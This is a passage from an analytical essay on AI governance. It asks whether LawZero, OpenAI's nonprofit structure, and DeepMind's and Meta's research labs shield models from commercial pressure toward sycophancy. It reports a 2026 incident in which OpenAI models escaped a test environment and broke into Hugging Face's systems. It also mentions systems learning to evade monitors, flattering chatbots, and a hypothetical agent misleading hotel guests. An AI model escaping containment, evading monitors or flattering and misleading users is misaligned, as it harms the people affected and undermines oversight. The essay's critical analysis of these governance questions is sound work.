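Even so, government money is probably safer than chatbot revenue for most questions. A company that depends on return visits has a reason to flatter every user about everything. The Canadian and German governments have no reason to care whether the café owner hears 40% or 80%. Political pressure would fall on a small number of questions about public policy, favored companies and the governments themselves. It could do serious damage there, but outsiders would know which answers to check.

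### A frontier model would cost billions

The C$300 million commitment is large for a research group but very small for a company that builds frontier models, the most capable of their time. If LawZero hired 200 people at an average cost of C$250,000 a year, staff costs alone would use up the full commitment in six years, leaving nothing for computers.

Bengio argues that Scientist AI need not cost more than an ordinary frontier model, because it could reuse most of the same techniques and data. But according to Wiblin's summary, LawZero would need billions of dollars to train one from scratch, and the money would have to come from companies, governments or philanthropists. Even US$2 billion would be about eight times the public commitment and earlier donations combined. A funder who could provide that much would have more influence than any of LawZero's present backers.

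Wiblin suggested that a company losing the current race might bet on Scientist AI to try to overtake its rivals. Bengio called this plausible. It would solve the funding problem, but the predictor would then belong to a company that has products to sell and may be desperate. LawZero could try to protect the predictor with a contract giving LawZero a veto over data, release criteria and changes to the training method. Its bargaining position would depend on how much the company needed its help once the method was public.

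LawZero could also raise the money from investors through a for-profit arm, as OpenAI did after starting as a nonprofit. Nothing it has announced suggests that it plans to, but its need for capital is likely to grow faster than donations can.

### Where customers would enter

Patriquin describes LawZero as building Scientist AI and developing "sellable products" from it in the same open-plan office. LawZero is hardly large enough now to separate the two kinds of work. But Ramadori can imagine it eventually having a staff of well over 300. At that size, it could keep its researchers apart from its sales staff if it wanted to.

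The first customers would probably be AI companies that buy the guardrail, and they may prefer a lenient one. Patriquin cites a Precedence Research forecast that worldwide sales of products for AI trust, risk and security will reach US$21 billion by 2035. Ramadori and Catherine Saine avoided his questions about how much LawZero might earn and talked instead about saving the world.

After the guardrail, Bengio wants to build an agent, a system that takes actions to achieve a goal. In its simplest form, the agent would ask the predictor about each possible action and choose the one with the highest value of

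P(G and S | a, x),

where a is the action, x is the situation, G means that the user's goal is achieved, and S means that a safety goal is achieved. Bengio told Wiblin that the predictor could also be trained in a modified way to act as an agent, with the same kind of mathematical guarantees.

The predictor would still have no goals of its own, but the customer would supply one. For example, a hotel website might use such an agent to write to guests, with "the guest books a room" as the goal. One possible message mentions that the rooms face a busy road and has a 20% chance of leading to a booking. Another leaves out the road and has a 35% chance. If both are almost certain to meet the safety goal, the agent would send the second. The guest would get a misleading message even though all the predictor's estimates were honest. Only a safety goal that ruled out misleading people would prevent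 this, and the hotel company might not choose one.

Bengio acknowledged this limit to Wiblin, saying that his guarantee concerns harmful things an AI might do of its own accord and doesn't stop bad people from using the AI for something bad. The limit also applies to users without bad intent, such as the hotel company, which is only doing ordinary marketing.

Saine has mentioned a third possibility, that LawZero will "maybe at the end" have a new model that competes with ChatGPT and Claude, which would fully restore the engagement incentive.

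LawZero's firewall has not yet been tested. LawZero has remained a nonprofit for about a year and a half, but it has had no large product revenue to tempt it to change. It is not publicly known to have given up a large contract or grant to protect its research. It also has no mass-market predictor whose answers outsiders could compare with and without customer pressure.

### Will it arrive too late?

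Wiblin reports two main criticisms of Scientist AI. Some critics doubt that it would be as safe in practice as it is in theory. Others think that frontier AI is advancing so quickly, and costs so much to match, that LawZero will finish too late to matter. Wiblin wondered why the big companies weren't investing heavily in Scientist AI if it could really make models more capable. Bengio answered that they didn't yet understand it because he hadn't published the mathematics. He and his colleagues have since published it.

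Bengio accepts that the project might not be ready in time, but he considers even a 1% chance of human extinction unacceptable and sees no better path. He also thinks it would be foolish to rely entirely on the companies' current approach, which he describes as a game of cat and mouse with systems that may learn to evade their monitors. This is a convincing argument for funding Scientist AI as one project among several, but it is no reason to expect the project to be ready in time.

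The guardrail is a better answer to the critics because it could be useful long before LawZero can afford a frontier model. It would attach to other companies' systems, so LawZero would not have to match everything those systems can do. The guardrail would still have to model their actions well enough to predict harm, which will get harder as the systems improve.

The fear of being late could weaken the firewall. LawZero criticizes market pressures on its homepage for putting speed of deployment ahead of safety and trustworthiness. But Bengio told Wiblin that he wants to speed up the work over the next year or two and will need more engineers and computing power. A team that believes it has only a few years may accept a funder's conditions that it would otherwise refuse, or release a guardrail after three months of checks instead of the planned six.

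## Did OpenAI's charter and nonprofit control hold?

Like LawZero, OpenAI started as a nonprofit laboratory with donated money and no product. Eleven years later, the nonprofit still appoints the directors of the company that makes ChatGPT, so its control has formally held. But its strongest remaining powers concern safety and security. There is no known case of its board making ChatGPT less agreeable or limiting the use of approval signals.

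### The promises of 2015, 2018 and 2019

OpenAI's founders launched it in December 2015 to develop AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its articles of incorporation also ruled out "the private gain of any person", as Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers, AI safety advocates and former OpenAI staff, points out in *An Open Letter*.

The charter followed in April 2018, with principles under four headings: broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperative orientation. Its most unusual promise is that if a safety-conscious project with good values comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. AGI here means highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI wrote the charter more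 than four years before it released ChatGPT, and none of the principles addresses whether a chatbot should tell its users the truth.

In 2019 OpenAI concluded that donations would never pay for enough computing power and created a for-profit subsidiary. The subsidiary's first investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and any profit above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board ran the business. Only directors without a financial stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

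On paper this was a strong organizational firewall, but the cap on profits did little to weaken the engagement incentive. Someone who invested $10 million could take out up to $1 billion, and would gain from every additional subscriber until they reached that limit.

### The board's attempt to remove Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal power to dismiss him, and investors had no vote. But more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many of these employees were due to sell some of their equity at a high price. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

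The dismissal is the clearest real example of Weiss's point about formal control, because OpenAI could not do without its staff.

The dismissal is a poor example of a board putting truth or safety before sales. OpenAI's published summary of a law firm's later review attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Directors who wanted to block a popular but flattering model might get more or less support from staff than these directors did, but they would know how this attempt to overrule management ended.

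### What the 2025 recapitalization changed

By December 2024 OpenAI wanted to end the nonprofit's control of the business. In *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, it argued that it again needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors on this scale wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". The business would become a public benefit corporation that ran itself, and a separate nonprofit would fund charitable work in areas such as health care and education.

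The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise the nonprofit, and both were already reviewing the plan. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), they prompted OpenAI to announce in 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in charge. OpenAI completed the revised plan on 28 October 2025. The table draws partly on a comparison of the old and new structures in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

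| Commitment | Before October 2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit status | A charity that controlled a capped-profit business | The charity survives as the OpenAI Foundation and owns about 26% of a company with ordinary shareholders |
| Charter | OpenAI's published principles | Still published, and the company has agreed to follow it, but it is not in the company's certificate of incorporation |
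| Capped profit | The nonprofit receives all profits above the caps | No caps |
| Nonprofit control | The nonprofit's board manages the business | The Foundation appoints the company's directors and must approve safety and security decisions |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit and excluded from Microsoft's license | No separate right for the Foundation, and Microsoft's rights no longer exclude AGI |

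The legal form therefore only partly passed the first of the three tests. The nonprofit still exists and has the deciding vote on who runs the company, but it lost the right to manage the business and its claim to unlimited profits above the caps. Not For Private Gain called the outcome "inherently contrary" to OpenAI's charitable mission but "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal. Both judgements seem fair. The improvement is good evidence that charity law can bind an AI company, because without the attorneys general the nonprofit would have had no more power than any other minority shareholder.

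Critics also point to a change in the mission statement on OpenAI's tax returns, which used to mention both safety and freedom from the need for financial returns. In an article carried by Fortune (2026), the nonprofit scholar Alnoor Ebrahim took the new wording as a sign that OpenAI now puts profit ahead of safety. But the legally important wording is in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and the attorneys general required OpenAI to keep that wording.

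### Who controls the company now

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion when the deal closed. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%. These stakes determine who benefits when the company grows. The Foundation controls the board through a separate class of stock, Class N, which only it holds and which lets it appoint every director and replace them at any time. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, note that the Foundation could sell its whole 26% and still control the board.

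The other shareholders have one way to push back, which is to remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but they can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If every ordinary share carries one vote and the Foundation votes against the removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it (66.7/74). If the Foundation's stake fell to 10%, they would need 74%. It would then be easier for shareholders to dismiss a director who was too strict about the mission, but the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

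The main weakness is that the two boards have almost the same members. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors, including Altman, are also directors of the company. If they approved a harmful product as company directors, they would have to discipline themselves as Foundation directors. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance" and to help the mission and commercial success advance together. Directors who attend the company's meetings are also less likely to learn about a product like ChatGPT only after its launch. But the overlap makes them less independent, and commercial success and truthful answers do not always go together.

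The agreements with the attorneys general required that, within a year, a second director besides the chair of the safety committee serve only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI act in line with human interests. He also joined the safety committee, and he attends the company's board meetings without a vote. California's version of the condition calls for a "current" nonprofit director, and Christiano was new, but even OpenAI's critics count the condition as met. He is unusually well suited to overseeing approval signals because he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback.

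The *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website run by some of these critics, graded the company in October 2026, a year after the agreement. It concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It also accused OpenAI's leaders of self-dealing, citing a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held personal equity. This is one side's assessment. A director's stake in a supplier does not prove that the contract was bad for OpenAI, but it does give the director a personal reason to want OpenAI to keep growing.

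The Foundation has its own financial reason to favor a chatbot that people keep coming back to, because a more valuable company gives it more money for good causes. By September 2026 its stake was worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), and it planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year. A product decision that raised the company's value by 1% would add about $2 billion to the Foundation's assets, twice the minimum it planned to spend. The Foundation also holds a warrant that gives it more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed when caution might be better.

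### What the California agreement covers

None of the 28 numbered clauses in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) mentions truthful answers, sycophancy, engagement, user ratings or advertising. The memorandum requires truth and accuracy only in the information that OpenAI gave the attorney general. It covers model behavior only indirectly, through four clauses on safety.

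Clause 8, the strongest, requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security issues. This goes well beyond the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, who must balance stockholders' interests against the public benefit. Clause 9 gives the Foundation's safety committee a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. Clause 11 confirms that the committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. In clause 12, OpenAI promises to keep taking measures to reduce risks to "teens and others".

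Whether these clauses could stop a flattering model depends on what counts as a safety issue. The agreement does not define the term generally, and the contract and the 2024 board resolution that set out the committee's powers are not public. A chatbot that encouraged a user's delusions would probably qualify. The committee might also bring milder sycophancy under clause 8 by ruling on it, because the clause covers everything the committee decides in that role. But a model that told the café owner 48% instead of 40% would not look much like a threat to safety or security, so the company's directors could weigh accuracy against the value of a happier customer.

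California enforces the agreement mainly through access to information. The attorney general's office can meet senior company executives every quarter, and it gets at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change in the company's mission or control. That notice gives the state time to sue, but the agreement doesn't give it a veto. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco, and the agreement doesn't give ChatGPT's users a right to bring a case.

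Clause 17 also requires the company to publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission. It had not published one by September 2026, shortly before the first was due. OpenAI could include calibration scores or explain how it uses thumbs-up data in these reports, but the clause doesn't require either.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, gave it $38 million in its early years. In August 2024 he sued in federal court, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors decided in less than two hours that he had brought his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment too late.

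The jury in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI answered only the first question on the verdict form, whether he had sued in time, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its answer and dismissed the claims as untimely. No court has therefore decided whether OpenAI's leaders betrayed its charitable purpose. OpenAI's lawyer called the verdict substantive and said that Musk had saved up his claims to use against a competitor. Musk's lawyer replied that the jury had made no finding on the charitable trust, which is the more accurate description of what it decided.

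Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the trial judge suggested an appeal would be hard to win. No ruling on an appeal has emerged since.

The dispute over whether Musk sued in time shows why mission drift is hard to challenge in court. He had three years to sue once the alleged breach was complete and he knew about it. OpenAI argued that this period had expired, since he stopped giving directly in 2017 and the for-profit arm dates from 2019. Musk argued that the decisive step was Microsoft's investment in 2023, which he said had removed the profit caps. A donor may have little harm to show after the first small step, and may be too late to sue once the change is obvious.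 Attorneys general are in a better position because OpenAI must notify them before making certain large changes.

### The planned stock listing

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for a public stock offering, as AsiaOne's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reports. Altman then told staff to expect a listing "within the next year", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’* (2026). By September, reports put the listing in 2027 or sooner.

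A public listing would bring in shareholders who never agreed to put the mission first and who would watch ChatGPT's growth every quarter. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights would survive a listing. These protections probably affect ChatGPT's answers less than the pressure on managers to show rising usage, which the Class N shares do not reduce.

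But the listing could also help outsiders learn what the safety committee can do. Companies that sell shares to the public have to tell investors about important risks, and a charity's right to halt a major product is clearly one of them. Aguilar and Bracy's coalition of more than 50 organizations has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, to pause the offering or attach conditions until OpenAI fully discloses its governance risks.

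### Has the board ever changed a product?

The best evidence that nonprofit control has held comes from Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. He testified at Musk's trial that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". The committee had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and he said nobody had resisted. A delay puts a company at a disadvantage when its rivals release new models every few months, so the committee's power is more than a formality.

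However, the models' names and the reasons for the delays are not public. The committee has had its current powers since September 2024, so both delays may have come before the recapitalization. It probably acted on safety or security grounds, since those are its job. OpenAI therefore partly passes the second test on safety, but there is no known case in which its board gave up users or revenue to keep ChatGPT's answers honest.

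An incident in 2026 raised doubts about how much the committee knows, even about safety. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 AI agents took part. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". It is not publicly known whether anyone told the safety committee about these earlier warnings. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation, and California's attorney general is also investigating.

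The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". If the committee has to rely on the company for warnings about rogue agents, it is unlikely to notice on its own that a product team has picked a model because users returned to it more often. It would need the A/B test results and someone with time to study them.

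### Economic research

Commercial pressure may also affect what research OpenAI publishes. In December 2025, WIRED reported that, according to people close to OpenAI's economic research team, the company had become reluctant to publish findings on how AI might harm the economy. One economist, Tom Cunningham, left after warning colleagues of a growing tension between rigorous analysis and advocacy for the company. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied to staff that OpenAI should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects, because it is an important actor in the economy. The company also defended its economists' work as rigorous.

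These accounts come mostly from unnamed or departing staff, and they don't show that OpenAI falsified any result. But choosing which results to publish can also distort the evidence. Suppose a company's economists complete ten studies of AI's effect on jobs, five encouraging and five worrying, and the company publishes all five encouraging studies but only one of the others. Each published study may be sound, but readers would see five encouraging results for every worrying one.

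The attorneys general set no condition that protects researchers' freedom to publish. The Foundation has a right to use the company's research and staff for its mission, so it could commission an independent study of ChatGPT's economic effects and publish the results. It already funds work on jobs and the economy.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

In 2024 Altman called advertising a last resort for OpenAI. In January 2026 the company announced it would test ads in ChatGPT, and the tests began in February with American users of the free version and the cheapest paid plan. OpenAI promised to label ads clearly, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers, and not let them influence those answers. It also promised to keep conversations private from advertisers and not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT.

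This published promise is an organizational firewall, much like a newspaper's separation of its newsroom from its advertising department. It is specific enough that regulators could treat a secret breach as consumer deception. If the café owner asks which espresso machine to buy, an ad for one brand may appear below the answer, but the ad should not move that brand up in the answer.

Even if OpenAI keeps this promise, advertising strengthens the engagement incentive. A subscriber pays the same amount however much she uses ChatGPT, so an extra conversation mainly adds to OpenAI's computing bill. With ads, an extra conversation can earn money. Suppose each conversation on the free version earns 2 cents after costs, and a more agreeable model raises the average from 100 to 110 conversations per user each month. With 500 million such users, OpenAI would earn another $100 million a month without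 any advertiser influencing an answer.

The promise not to optimize for time spent only partly addresses this danger, because a company could get users to return more often without making their visits longer, and OpenAI's product team was already watching return visits. Zoë Hitzig, an economist who resigned from OpenAI as the ad tests began, made a similar argument in the New York Times. She did not think advertising was wrong in itself and expected the first ads to follow the company's rules, but she worried that the revenue would give OpenAI a growing reason to override those rules later.

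OpenAI argues that ads pay for wide access to ChatGPT, which fits a mission of benefiting everyone. This is a serious argument, because hundreds of millions of people use the free version and computing power is expensive. But it also makes the mission a weak defense against engagement incentives. If more users mean more benefit to humanity, directors who care only about the mission may approve the popular version of a model because it attracts more users, just as directors who care only about profit would.

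### The return of user signals

Altman's call for "better use of user signals" became public in December 2025, about five weeks after the recapitalization. According to press accounts of his memo, he declared a "code red" because Google was catching up, and postponed other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT. Management chose to rely more on approval signals within months of the worst known failure those signals had caused, and there is no sign that the Foundation's board reviewed the decision. The memo doesn't prove, however, that OpenAI returned to the training methods behind the GPT-4o update.

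Stronger nonprofit control might not have made much difference. When OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, the profit caps were still in place and the nonprofit's board still had the power to manage the business. OpenAI failed the third test, on whether the model's answers stayed free of the pressure, under the stronger of its two structures. The later recapitalization can't explain that failure, and returning to the 2019 structure would not by itself prevent another. The directors could have banned training on thumbs-up clicks at any time, but they needed to know that engineers were using the clicks and understand why that mattered.

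## Did research stay separate from products at Google DeepMind and Meta?

OpenAI developed and sold ChatGPT from a single organization. Google and Meta initially kept research more separate from products. Each had a research laboratory with its own leaders and scientific aims, while other groups made the products. This arrangement lasted eight or nine years at both companies, but little of it remains.

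### What DeepMind's founders asked for

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to develop AGI. Google bought it in January 2014. The magazine article *DeepMind and Google* puts the price at $600 million, while Sifted journalist Tim Smith puts it at $400 million.

DeepMind's founders wanted Google's money and computers but didn't want one company to have sole control of a very powerful AI. Google promised to set up an ethics board, and the terms of the sale reportedly ruled out military uses of DeepMind's technology. *DeepMind and Google* describes a written agreement that would give the ethics board control of any AGI the laboratory created.

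The AGI agreement was ambitious, but it would have no effect until someone decided that AGI had arrived, and a company makes thousands of product decisions before then. Google and DeepMind also declined to say who sat on the board, so outsiders can't tell whether the board ever refused anything.

In practice, DeepMind had a lot of freedom for years, as Smith describes. It used that freedom for long projects such as AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But Google owned and funded the laboratory, so the freedom lasted only as long as Google allowed it.

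### The promise about patients' data

DeepMind's most specific promises concerned Streams, a phone app for alerting doctors and nurses when a patient's test results look dangerous. The app did not use AI. DeepMind developed it with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, which gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. People worried mainly that these records would end up with Google.

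According to ITPro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division*, Suleyman answered that DeepMind operated autonomously and that patient data would "at no stage" be linked to Google's accounts, products or services. A second hospital trust, Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust, told its patients the same in *New technology partnership to help patient safety and care*, adding "under any circumstances". DeepMind also published its hospital contracts and, in 2016, set up and paid for a panel of independent reviewers.

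In July 2017 the UK's data protection regulator had already said it was not satisfied that the Royal Free had a legal basis for using the records to test the app. In its response, DeepMind (2017) stressed that the regulator had also found that the hospital controlled the data throughout and that DeepMind acted on the hospital's instructions.

The reviewers criticized the company that paid them. According to TechCrunch, DeepMind was supplying Streams almost free for the first five years, and the panel warned in 2018 that bundling the app with DeepMind's data system could give the company "excessive monopoly power". The panel also urged DeepMind to explain how the health business would make money. In private, members reportedly questioned their access to information, the force of their recommendations, and whether DeepMind could stay independent of Google (Wall Street Journal, cited in Engadget's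 *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*).

On 13 November 2018 DeepMind announced that the team behind its Streams app would join Google. *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) explained that Google could help bring the app to far more patients and had just hired a prominent health executive, David Feinberg. The Verge (2018) reported that only the commercial team would move, while the researchers working on eye disease and breast cancer would stay at DeepMind. DeepMind therefore kept research and products apart, but only by handing the product, and the staff who dealt with patients' records, to Google, which it had promised to keep at a distance.

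The review panel also closed. DeepMind said the panel had suited a British company and the team would now be part of something global, according to BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*. Medical Device Network later reported that Google had no plans to set up a similar panel or publish its hospital contracts.

Whether DeepMind broke its promise depends on how one reads the promise. The hospitals still controlled the records, and there is no public evidence that Google linked them to anyone's account. MIT Technology Review said only that DeepMind seemed to be weakening its commitment. Sam Smith of the privacy group MedConfidential told The Verge that the founders had been adamant about not giving data to Google, but that this "didn't cover Alphabet giving all of DeepMind Health to Google". Alphabet is the parent company of both Google and DeepMind.

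A firewall around a predictor could have the same gap. If a company's rules allow only the research group to choose checkpoints, the company can still let a product manager choose them by moving her into that group. A rule that excludes anyone whose pay or targets depend on usage from the choice would be harder to get around, because it would still apply after a reorganization.

The reason for the transfer did not hold up well either. In August 2021 Google confirmed that it was shutting Streams down.

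### Why Alphabet refused

DeepMind's managers spent years negotiating with Google for more independence. They proposed options including a partial spinout and the kind of legal structure nonprofits use. Google ended the talks in April 2021, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

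This was probably because DeepMind had lost £477 million in 2019 and its parent was covering the losses. DeepMind could not threaten to leave unless it had another backer, and any backer able to cover such losses would probably have wanted products too. Weiss asks whom an organization can't do without, and for DeepMind the answer was its parent.

### ChatGPT, Gemini and the end of the distance

After ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, Google feared for its search business and declared a "code red". DeepMind had stayed separate from Google Brain, Google's other large AI research team, through years of financial losses. In April 2023, Google merged the two to form Google DeepMind. Hassabis told staff that the merger would help them work faster, collaborate better and make decisions more simply, according to BestHub's *Google Merges DeepMind and Google Brain into Google DeepMind*.

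The merged laboratory's main job became Gemini, Google's family of models and the chatbot built on them. In October 2024 Google moved the team that runs the Gemini app into the laboratory. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said this would improve feedback loops and get new models into the app sooner. Such feedback can include reports of bugs and wrong answers, which a good laboratory should want, but the move also let signals of user approval reach the laboratory more directly.

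DeepMind next made it harder to publish research. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish (Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025). The aim was to stop rivals from benefiting, which is a reasonable commercial worry, since Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

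Selective publication harms the scientific record more than a six-month delay, which does little harm if the paper eventually appears. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said that DeepMind had held back work showing Google's models performing poorly. It had also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, so it was not simply publishing whatever made Google look good. The papers on Google's own models matter most for a predictor, because a laboratory that won't publish its models' weak results is unlikely to publish poor calibration scores.

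Fortune (2026) reports that DeepMind lost staff as the rules tightened, according to the talent-data firm Zeki, which thinks the rules may have made the laboratory less attractive. But 60% of the people who left over 12 months went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, which suggests that they were not mainly trying to escape commercial products. Employees gave Beatrice Nolan other reasons for the departures, including rivals' pay offers, burnout and the chance to own shares in a company before it went public.

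### Where DeepMind stands now

In August 2026 Hassabis stopped running DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over without the title of chief executive. In Google's announcement, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis explain that Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai and oversees Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app. The stated purpose was to let Hassabis concentrate on AGI and science while the laboratory moved faster. Hassabis described DeepMind as "the AI engine room of Google".

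One executive is therefore responsible for both the research and an app with more than 950 million monthly users. If a franker version of Gemini drove away 1% of them, he would have to explain the loss of about 9.5 million users to Pichai. He might still release it, but the company no longer has a separate research chief whose job would be to argue for releasing it.

*Google’s DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several engineers feared the "firewall between DeepMind and parent Google" was breaking down. In Nolan's longer article, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), one of them calls the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Google disputes this and says that DeepMind keeps separate leadership and research autonomy. In *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, Peers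 thinks the news meant little because Kavukcuoglu was already running the laboratory day to day. If Peers is right, the important changes were the earlier merger and the transfer of the app team.

DeepMind has also broken up the AlphaFold team. The Next Web reports that DeepMind reassigned most of the original paper's authors over about a year, that nearly a quarter left the company, and that the work is now part of a wider effort around Gemini. DeepMind describes this as a change of scientific strategy, from dedicated teams working on single grand challenges to more general systems, and outside scientists mostly accept that explanation. In Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, the computational biologist Debora Marks says she would have done the same because the team had largely solved its problem. The database and prediction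 server remain available. The breakup is weak evidence of commercial pressure, though a similar project would now have to compete with Gemini for people and computing.

Google and DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute in September 2026. Curi (2026) describes it in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* as a forum for their own and outside researchers. A forum cannot replace a laboratory that decides how to train its own models, though it may produce good discussion.

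### Meta's laboratory for fundamental research

Facebook, now Meta, set up its AI research laboratory, FAIR, in December 2013. It hired Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, to run it, and let him keep a part-time post at New York University. FAIR worked much like a university department. It published its research openly and gave away its software, including PyTorch, which became a standard tool for building AI models. It had no ethics board or founding agreement, and its independence depended on LeCun's standing and Mark Zuckerberg's support.

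FAIR moved toward the product groups in stages.

| Date | Change | Meta's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | LeCun becomes chief AI scientist, and a new executive, Jérôme Pesenti, runs both research and applied AI | One person should oversee all AI work and connect it to products |
| June 2022 | FAIR joins Reality Labs, the division that makes headsets, and other AI teams join product groups | A central AI organization found it hard to integrate its work deeply into products |
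| February 2023 | A new product group for generative AI brings together staff from across the company | Faster progress on AI features for Meta's apps |
| January 2024 | FAIR moves closer to the generative AI group | Future products will need general intelligence |
| August 2025 | FAIR becomes one of four groups in Meta Superintelligence Labs | FAIR's ideas should feed into the company's largest training runs |
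| October 2025 | Meta cuts about 600 jobs in the new organization, including some at FAIR | A smaller team needs fewer conversations to reach a decision |

The 2022 reorganization came before ChatGPT, so competition from OpenAI can't explain all of the changes. Meta was already unhappy with how slowly research reached its products. But it created the generative AI product group three months after ChatGPT's launch, and that affected FAIR more than the earlier reorganizations had. FAIR researchers had built the first Llama language model, released the same month. The new group took over later versions, which were the work management cared about most.

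After losing his job in October 2025, Yuandong Tian, a research director at FAIR, wrote that Meta had moved him and colleagues out of the laboratory in January 2025 to help with problems in Llama 4. A company can weaken a laboratory this way without changing its name, budget or stated mission. If it lends ten of the laboratory's 40 best researchers to a product team for six months, the laboratory loses an eighth of those 40 researchers' combined working time for the year, and long projects probably suffer more than that.

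Llama 4 disappointed many users in April 2025, and Zuckerberg responded by hiring Alexandr Wang, the head of the data-labeling company Scale AI, to run a new superintelligence organization. Within it, a small group called TBD Lab trains the largest models, and the October layoffs did not include that group. Under the August 2025 plan, FAIR develops ideas that TBD Lab can try at scale. FAIR can still study questions with no obvious product, but whoever controls the big training runs decides which of its ideas go into models that people use.

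LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving to start his own company. He was reportedly unhappy about tighter rules on publishing FAIR's work. He also disagreed with Meta's scientific direction. He has long argued that language models alone will not lead to human-level intelligence, and he wanted to build systems that learn how the physical world works. He said this research would have many uses outside Meta's business and could have more impact in an independent company. His startup still has commercial owners, because it has investors, but they may be more patient than Meta.

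That spring, insiders had told Fortune that FAIR was slowly dying. LeCun, who was still at Meta, called it a new beginning in which the lab would return to long-term research.

### Does research have to become a product?

Both companies had a serious argument for moving research closer to products. A method for detecting kidney failure doesn't help patients if it is only published in a journal. Someone has to build the app, get hospitals to use it and fix it when it breaks, and research laboratories are usually bad at this. The argument also applies to a predictor, because a calibrated forecast of 40% is useless to the café owner if she never sees it.

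The best reply is AlphaFold, which Hassabis made widely available for free. Sherwood News reports that more than 2 million researchers in 190 countries have used AlphaFold2. They needed a database and a server, but Google didn't need to sell them anything. However, they were scientists who could check its predictions in experiments, so they had less use for a friendly interface than the café owner would. A predictor for the public would need product designers, but the people who choose its checkpoints wouldn't have to report to the same manager.

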